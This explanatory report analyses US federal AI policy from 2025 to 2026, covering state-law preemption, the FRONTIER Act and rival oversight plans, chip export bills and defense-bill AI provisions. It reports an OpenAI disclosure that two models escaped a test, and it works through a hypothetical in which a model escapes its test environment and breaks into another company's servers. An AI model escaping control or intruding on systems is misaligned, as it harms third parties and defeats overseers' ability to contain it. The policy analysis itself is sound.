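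Trump signed an executive order on December 11 that tried to do some of the same work without Congress. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has the full text. It directed:

- the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some leftover broadband money to states that had them
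- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws
- the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs"
- White House advisers to draft a law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with the order

The order displaced no state law and imposed no duties on developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation, Calls for National* (2025) explained that the order lacked the force of law and depended on agencies to act. Another firm, Gibson Dunn, told businesses in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) to keep complying with state laws. The FCC standard was the only proposed federal substitute that an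 agency might adopt without new legislation, but Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* argued that the FCC had no authority to impose it because the commission regulates communications providers rather than AI developers.

The order criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A leaked November draft had also called California's SB 53 "complex and burdensome", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The signed version dropped that criticism but still told the Commerce Department to look for disclosure requirements that might violate the First Amendment, which could include California's.

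The legislative draft could not preempt state laws on child safety, state purchasing of AI or most data center matters. The child-safety exemption addressed one of the main complaints about the summer's ban, but it applied only to the proposed law, so the Justice Department could still oppose a state law on a related subject in court. In August 2026 it backed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

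### The new price of preemption

After the second defeat, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* called preemption without a meaningful federal substitute "dead in the water". That seems mostly right as a prediction about Congress, because reconciliation is a poor fit for a ban on state laws and any other route through the Senate would normally need Democratic votes.

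Industry groups had already begun to offer more concessions. Late in the defense bill fight, Nathan Leamer, who runs an organization funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a framework that Transformer thought would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft combined duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws targeting model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

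Delay now favored the states, since their laws stayed in force while Congress argued. But 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

These defeats gave the sponsors of oversight bills leverage, but also left them with the problem of satisfying both states and companies. A federal floor would satisfy Bonta but give companies little of what they had asked for, because a developer would still have to report within 24 hours in the strict state and would now have to meet a federal deadline as well. Full preemption would give companies a single rule, but states could no longer correct it if Congress made it too weak.

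## The FRONTIER Act and other federal oversight proposals of 2026

After the defeats of 2025, supporters of preemption had to offer federal safety rules in return. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft meant to make that trade. By late November they had turned part of it into a bill, and Trahan had outlined a revision. Senators, other House members and the AI company Anthropic had also drawn up their own plans. No committee appears to have voted on any of these proposals.

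### The Great American AI Act

The draft, called the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its safety duties would have applied to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to report serious incidents and publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

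Federally licensed independent organizations would have audited the companies twice a year. The draft put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, in charge of the audits and the reporting rules. It would have moved CAISI out of the department's standards institute and authorized $100 million a year for it, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traced the text establishing CAISI in law to the Future of AI Innovation Act, a version of which a Senate committee had approved in 2024.

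In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still have enforced laws on how people use AI, such as rules on deepfakes. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the ban covered the development of any model, not just frontier models. Because the federal duties covered only the largest developers, smaller ones would have been free of state development rules without getting federal ones.

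Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the text drew no distinction between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

Reaction to the draft focused mainly on preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican,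 called preemption a "non-starter", though many in the industry and in the Trump administration wanted it.

OpenAI had published its own plan two days before the draft came out. The plan would require developers to submit models to CAISI for evaluation before release but would not let CAISI block their release, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill similarly requires testing but does not require models to pass.

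### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It contained only the frontier safety part of the draft, heavily revised. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts reinforcement learning toward it, which Romney's framework had left unclear. It divides developers into three tiers, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

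- **Frontier developers** have trained a model above the threshold, or started to. They must report serious incidents, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it.
- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year.
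- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They must also hire a licensed evaluator to assess them continually.

A company has to pass both tests to move up a tier. A startup that had spent $3 billion training models but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents to the government but would not need a safety framework or an audit, even if its models were as capable as any other company's.

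An auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An evaluator must judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough, and must report at least every six months.

A developer could release a model without Commerce's approval, as long as it published its report, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the release. Large developers would have to register to build or run frontier models, but the bill gives the department no grounds for refusing a registration.

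A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the evaluators. This position replaces the role that the June draft gave CAISI. The bill also drops the draft's $100 million a year and authorizes no other funding for this work except fees that cover registration.

#### Emergency orders

The bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

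An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. This closes much of the gap that MIRI criticized in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which focused on release. An order would also normally apply to later models trained largely on the restricted model's output, so a company could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly working with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

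The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations of the act. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also face ten years in prison.

The section would also bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The administration could presumably still act on other grounds, such as export control.

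### The proposals that followed

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a release from Lieu's office, says OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped a test. The two bills would give emergency powers to different departments, and the FRONTIER Act is written to be the only route for such orders, so Congress could not pass both without reconciling them.

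The Senate plan is known mainly from a September Reuters report based on two aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and how much power to give the government.

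A duty of care could be the strongest or weakest part of that plan, depending on who could enforce it. If victims could sue, developers might be liable for a careless design even if they had filed every report on time. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty, its strength would depend on how willing the agency was to act.

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. They seem right about evaluators, because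 without licensing a developer could hire a firm with low standards and the government could not disqualify that firm.

Two more plans came out on November 19. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update keeps independent evaluators and penalties, and adds corrective orders, an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, and federal minimum standards for state law.

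The floor is a big change because it would give up the July bill's uniformity, and with it much of what companies wanted from a federal law. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the July bill, had praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of 50 state ones.

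The other plan was an outline of the SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. One Republican's support is weak evidence about the party, but it shows that support for a federal floor is not limited to Democrats.

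The table compares the July bill with the Senate and SAFE AI plans, which were both still unfinished.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) | SAFE AI outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Makers of the most capable models | Frontier developers |
| Testing | Licensed evaluators assess the largest companies at least every six months | Disputed; Klobuchar wants government experts involved | Outside checks |
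| Power to stop a release | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block some unsafe models | Emergency power for serious and immediate danger |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day for most violations, $10 million for defying an emergency order | No amount reported | Civil penalties, no amount announced |
| State law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws | Leaves stricter state laws in force |

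### When a model breaks out of a test

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers at one of the largest developers discover that a model has escaped its test environment and broken into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the model's weights are still secure.

#### Under the FRONTIER Act

The developer would have to report to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because loss of control is a "critical safety incident" even if it causes no harm. The 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The June draft would have allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post. If the model had instead disrupted a hospital and put patients in imminent danger, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

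The bill doesn't define loss of control. A developer that shut the model down within minutes might report nothing, arguing that it never lost control. It would risk a penalty of $1 million for each day of a violation.

The bill also doesn't require the developer to tell the company whose servers the model broke into. That company could report the break-in only if it noticed it, since the government would accept reports from the public. State attorneys general who had signed up for the reports would also get a copy.

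If the developer's licensed evaluator concluded from the escape that an earlier finding of adequate safeguards no longer held, it would have seven days to report that conclusion and recommend fixes. The developer would then have another seven days to describe its response. If the evaluator decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

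The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the order could come first. An order served on March 1 would work like this:

1. The developer must stop, or accept whatever restrictions the order sets, by the dates given in the order.
2. It has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order.
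3. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide.
4. The provisional order expires by April 15 at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
5. A final order issued on April 15 lasts until July 14. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding that the danger continues.

The developer could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could delay a product launch by six weeks, and if the Secretary then let it expire, a court might never review it.

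It is less clear whether this break-in would justify an order at all. Hacking one company does far less than $1 billion in damage, but the test concerns what the model might do next. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this definition could cover a model that poses a risk now, even if any disaster is years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the sponsors should fix the definition rather than rely on that.

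#### Under the other plans

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down an AI model that could cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

The Senate plan would reportedly give the government power over the release of models. If the escaped model was an unreleased prototype, the government might be able to stop the company from selling it later but not from continuing to test it. Since the escape happened during testing, the plan would not address the immediate danger unless the negotiators also cover internal use.

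Anthropic's version would require the government to show a judge that there was an imminent catastrophic risk before the company had to stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would stop first and go to court later. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so Anthropic's approach would not always be slow. But the government would need evidence, perhaps on the day of the escape, that might exist only inside the company.

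The SAFE AI outline would require an incident report and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs's announcement gives no deadline for the report and does not name the official who would order a model stopped.

California already requires reports to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The July bill would replace the state deadline with a faster federal one, which is a point in its favor.

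### The main criticisms

#### State laws

The July bill overrides far fewer state laws than the June draft. It overrides them only on developers' disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where these concern catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, switched to supporting the bill because of this change, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which had an interest in publicizing the switch. ARI was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) suggests.

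But the June ban would have ended after three years, and the July version has no end date. If Congress set weak rules and never updated them, states could not step in on those three subjects.

The wording is also unclear about existing state laws. The provision bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, which could mean only laws passed after the act. But the sponsors meant to cover existing laws too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they were targeting.

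If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill would leave a period when some of the most important rules existed in neither state nor federal law. It sets no delay for preemption, so it would override state rules on the day it became law. But the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and developers would have a year to publish safety frameworks. Congress could easily prevent this gap by delaying preemption until each federal rule took effect, and a federal floor would avoid the problem entirely.

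#### Evaluators that companies choose

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own evaluator. Evaluators that wanted repeat business would have a reason to go easy on their clients, much as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

The bill would use the threat of losing a license to hold evaluators accountable. The department would have to revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Evaluators would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they still were.

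One supporter, quoted in a release archived by Capitol Releases, said the approach would create "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". However, a licensed evaluator could be sued over a catastrophe only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary, because few small firms could risk being sued over a billion-dollar disaster. But it makes the threat of losing a license almost the only way to hold evaluators accountable, and an official might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three firms could do the job.

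ARI has proposed that the government do most of the checking itself and eventually assign evaluators to companies. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would require the government to hire many scarce experts, as would the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Congress could instead let private firms do the checking but have the government assign them, so that companies could not pick their own evaluators.

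Evaluators would also take a long time to start work. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the department licensed the first evaluator that October, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire one. The first report might not be due until April 2029.

#### Advice that companies can ignore

An evaluator can recommend a fix, and the developer must describe what it is doing or plans to do about it, but the bill does not directly require the developer to make the fix. The Under Secretary could write rules making some fixes mandatory. Without such rules, the government's next step is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious weakness that does not pose such a risk could remain for months.

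The corrective orders in Trahan's November update would presumably fill this gap by letting the government require a specific fix. They look like the most useful addition to the bill, although their value depends largely on how serious a problem must be before the government can issue one.

#### Weighing benefits against disasters

Evaluators have to decide whether a company's safeguards are strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill tells them to consider the size and probability of both, which suggests a calculation like this:

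expected loss = probability of disaster × cost of disaster

The definition sets no upper limit on risk. A model with a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $20 billion, so it passes if its benefits are worth $50 billion. If its benefits were worth $500 billion, it would pass even with a 49 percent chance of the same disaster, which no sensible evaluator would accept. The definition also counts benefits that may go mainly to the company and its customers, while other people bear much of the risk.

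The best defense of the test is that a rule allowing no risk would ban every frontier model. The department could also set minimum requirements for evaluations, and an obvious one would be a cap on the probability of disaster.

#### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This protects small companies by keeping the agency from gradually extending its reach to them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* similarly argued that the spending tests would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

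But if more efficient training methods let someone use only 10²⁵ operations to train a model that could help design a biological weapon, Congress would have to change the law to cover it. The emergency power would not cover the model either, because it applies only to frontier models above the threshold.

#### Missing whistleblower protection

The June draft included whistleblower protections for employees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. An employee could still report an incident confidentially as a member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it. State whistleblower laws would probably still apply, because the bill overrides rules on what developers disclose, not on what their employees do.

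This matters most for incidents during internal testing, such as the one in the example. If a company decides not to report an escape, its own staff may be the only people who know it happened.

#### One official's power over a company

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. Because the President can fire the Secretary, a President could push for an order against a company for political reasons. The bill requires a written explanation for a final order, a hearing if the company asks for one, and notice to Congress within three days of any order. Even with these safeguards, a political order could do a lot of damage before a court reviewed it.

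The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* nevertheless defended the bill, including its emergency power. The need to act quickly is a good reason to let the order come before the lawsuit, but a weaker reason to keep the courts out for as long as 45 days. A judge could hold a hearing within a week or two while the order stayed in force, which would keep most of the speed and reduce the risk of abuse.

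### Have the proposals stalled?

Most of these plans have not reached the stage at which a bill can stall:

- **Great American AI Act:** a discussion draft. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of it.
- **FRONTIER Act:** an introduced bill. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee on July 23, and LegiScan still listed nothing after that in early September. Trahan's November update is a summary awaiting its text.
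- **AI Kill Switch Act:** an introduced bill.
- **Senate plan:** an unpublished draft as of mid-September. Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess to focus on child safety, then said in September that the committee might hold one.
- **Anthropic's bill:** a leaked draft by a company, which has no formal status in Congress.
- **SAFE AI Act:** an outline. Its sponsors were still asking for comments in November and working with the committees of jurisdiction.

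H.R. 9925 itself can fairly be called "stalled", since it apparently had not had a committee vote when Trahan released her update nearly four months after its introduction. In September, Trahan and Beyer had led a bipartisan group urging House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

The sponsors kept changing their proposals in response to criticism. Between June and November, the Obernolte–Trahan plan went from a three-year ban on state laws on AI development to a narrower override and then, in Trahan's version, to a federal floor. The Senate plan and the November outlines are unfinished. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the two November plans are most likely drafts for the next one.

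## What became law and what only advanced, 2023–2026

By December 8, 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main bills on chip exports or frontier AI oversight. Three chip bills had passed one chamber, but no bill putting safety duties on AI developers had advanced beyond committee.

The table leaves out plans that no member introduced as a bill, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing framework.

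| Measure | Furthest stage reached | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| **Export bills** | | |
| ENFORCE Act | Committee, May 22, 2024 | Expired January 3, 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | One chamber (Senate, inside the defense bill), October 9, 2025 | Negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Introduced, December 4, 2025 | No committee vote known |
| Remote Access Security Act | One chamber (House), January 12, 2026 | In Senate Banking, August 2026 |
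| AI OVERWATCH Act | Committee, January 21, 2026 | Version in the final defense text, awaiting votes |
| Chip Security Act | Committee, March 2026 | Version in the final defense text, awaiting votes |
| MATCH Act | Committee, by mid-July 2026 | Version in the final defense text, awaiting votes |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | One chamber (Senate), May 20, 2026 | Waiting in the House |
| **Oversight bills** | | |
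| Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill | Committee, reported December 18, 2024 | Expired January 3, 2025 |
| Romney bill (S. 5616) | Introduced, December 19, 2024 | Expired January 3, 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Introduced, September 29, 2025 | In Senate Commerce, September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July 23, 2026 | No committee vote known |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, July 2026 | No committee vote known |
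| **Other AI measures** | | |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | One chamber (House, inside the tax and spending bill), May 22, 2025 | Senate removed it July 1, 2025 |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese technology | Law, December 18, 2025 | In force |
| Rules on military and intelligence use of AI | Law, December 18, 2025 | In force |

Measures that passed one chamber did so in very different ways. GAIN and the ban on state laws passed inside much larger bills, while the House held a recorded vote on the Remote Access Security Act itself. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act because no senator objected, which is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than a large recorded majority.

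The Thune–Klobuchar bill is the only oversight bill in the table that a committee approved. It would have required companies to assess AI systems used for purposes such as running critical infrastructure, regardless of model size, so it was not really a frontier bill.

### Four smaller export bills

#### The ENFORCE Act: exporting models

The ENFORCE Act covered AI models rather than chips. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024 with colleagues from both parties. It would have let the Commerce Department require licenses to export certain AI systems, or for Americans to help foreigners develop them. It was aimed at systems that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control.

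Unlike chips, model weights are files that don't have to pass through customs. Export rules generally don't cover published information, so the government's authority over freely downloadable weights was doubtful. Open-source developers worried that the bill would let officials stop them from publishing models at all.

The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, two weeks after its introduction, but it never reached the House floor. Within days of the bill's expiry, BIS used its existing powers to control exports of the most advanced closed model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been rescinded. The bill would have mattered more for open weights, which the rule did not cover.

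#### The SAFE Chips Act: a 30-month freeze

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, as Congress was dropping GAIN from the defense bill. The act would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny licenses to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chip more advanced than those it already allowed. After that, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before loosening the rules.

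Four days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The freeze would have blocked those sales, because until then the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy was the much weaker H20.

If Congress had enacted the bill that month, the freeze would have lasted until June 2028. The Blackwell ban in the fiscal 2027 defense text could end at about the same time at the earliest. But that ban does not cover the H200, so sponsors of chip limits have in effect given up on restricting the H200 to win a ban on more powerful chips.

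#### The Remote Access Security Act: renting chips

Export law covers sending a chip across a border, but not a Chinese company's use of the chip over the internet. In the House debate, Bill Huizenga argued for closing that gap, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The House's *Remote Access Security Act* mostly inserts the words "remote access" into the Export Control Reform Act wherever the statute mentions exports and transfers. BIS could then require licenses for remote use and punish violations, much as it does for shipments. The bill's definition of remote access doesn't require the chip to be abroad, so it could cover a company in Shanghai remotely using a rented chip in Virginia.

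The bill that the House passed covers remote access by any foreign person if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A future Secretary could therefore require licenses for remote access by customers in friendly countries. The department would have to keep two committees informed but would not need their approval. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill a little inaccurately when he told the House that it defined remote access as access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text has no such list.

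The bill allows the administration to act but does not require it to, although Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said it "demands that the administration act". An administration that wanted Chinese companies to keep renting American chips could leave the new power unused. The remote-access provision in the December defense text would be stronger if it works as Chris McGuire described it to Shepardson and Freifeld, because it would require Commerce to impose a license requirement.

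The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, after the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House vote was well above the two-thirds majority the bill needed. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, according to Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), but that version expired in the Senate. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still showed the new version in the Senate Banking Committee.

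#### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act: paying for tips

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report smuggling. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, modeled it on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), someone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collected.

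The awards could be very large. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each carried out deals worth more than $100 million. A civil fine for an export violation can be as much as twice the value of the transaction. For a $100 million deal, that gives:

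- maximum fine: 2 × $100 million = $200 million
- award: 10 to 30 percent of $200 million = $20 million to $60 million

But the award depends on the fines the government collects, not the fines it imposes. If a front company paid $5 million of its fine and then vanished, the informant would get between $500,000 and $1.5 million. An informant whose tip led to a seized shipment but no fine might get nothing. The bill lists seizures among the outcomes the program should reward, but its section on awards mentions only fines, an omission the House could easily fix.

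Informants don't have to be American, which suits this kind of crime. A warehouse worker in Southeast Asia who saw servers being repacked, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, could report it anonymously through a lawyer, though the Commerce Department could require a name before paying. The bill would also let informants who face retaliation sue in US courts for their job back and double back pay, which would help an employee in California much more than one in Malaysia.

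Compliance and internal audit staff face stricter conditions, so that they don't keep quiet at work and collect an award instead. They generally can't get an award unless they have told the right people inside their company and waited 120 days. Exceptions apply if the company is obstructing an investigation or is likely to cause significant financial harm. An auditor who discovered a warehouse of dummy servers might qualify under the obstruction exception, but a strict reading could still make them wait four months.

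The Commerce Department would have 60 days to judge whether each report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would then update the informant every 90 days (Warner's office incorrectly said every 30). The bill provides no new money, so BIS would have to cover the program's costs until fines came in. If thousands of people filed weak tips in the hope of an award, meeting the 60-day deadline could take staff away from serious cases.

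Tips seem like a cheap addition to tracking. *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (Fang, 2026) describes a Georgia case in which three people allegedly conspired in 2023 to send chips to China through Thailand. Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026. An insider might have alerted investigators before the chips left, though this could not have shortened the court process.

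The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version on May 20, after taking the bill out of the Banking Committee by unanimous consent. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the latest action as "held at the desk", which means the House has received the bill but not sent it to a committee, so House leaders could bring it up directly. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) named three export bills in the December defense text. This bill was not among them, though a text that long could contain parts of it.

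### What the defense bills enacted

Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill. Almost all of it concerns how the government uses AI. The fiscal 2024 act, for example, created a program to pay outsiders for finding flaws in the Pentagon's AI models and a prize competition for tools that detect and label AI-generated content. The fiscal 2025 act wrote the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law.

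The fiscal 2026 act went further.

#### Rules for the military and intelligence agencies

Section 1533 directs the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems, covering testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. This is probably the closest the act comes to the evaluations in the oversight bills, but the department will set the criteria and judge its own systems against them. Kraus doubted that the result would be as cautious as the law's wording, because the Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

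Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and plan for advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The enacted text doesn't define AGI, but an earlier version described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee can propose policies for reducing risks, but it has no power over what private companies train or release.

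Two other sections restrict products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Section 6604 effectively bans its app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Section 1532 is broader and bans all of DeepSeek's models from the Defense Department, along with models from companies linked to its funder. Neither section stops an American hospital or software company from downloading and using a DeepSeek model.

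Some of these rules will affect private developers through their contracts. Section 1513 orders security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and these will become requirements in all relevant contracts. A developer can avoid the standards by turning down the contract. The rules do not apply to an American company that sells its model only to businesses and consumers, even if it trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the usual threshold in oversight bills.

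#### Limits on investment

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, by contrast, binds private companies. It restricts American investment in AI, semiconductors and other sensitive technologies linked to China and other countries of concern. President Biden had used emergency powers to start a similar program by executive order in 2023. The act gives the Treasury Department clear authority to run and change that program. It also authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times the annual amount the department had requested in early 2024.

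Under Treasury's existing rules, Americans generally can't make certain investments in a Chinese company developing an AI model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and they have to report investments at lower compute levels. Federal rules therefore already use training compute as a sign of danger, but they use it to limit American investment in Chinese developers rather than to set requirements for American developers.

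Investment limits also don't replace chip controls. The COINS Act may apply if an American fund invests $50 million in a Beijing AI company, but BIS regulates Nvidia's sale of $50 million of chips to the same company. The two overlap somewhat, since the company could use the fund's money to rent chips abroad. But large Chinese technology companies already have plenty of money, so a shortage of chips probably limits them more than a loss of American investment.

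### Does the defense bill make the difference?

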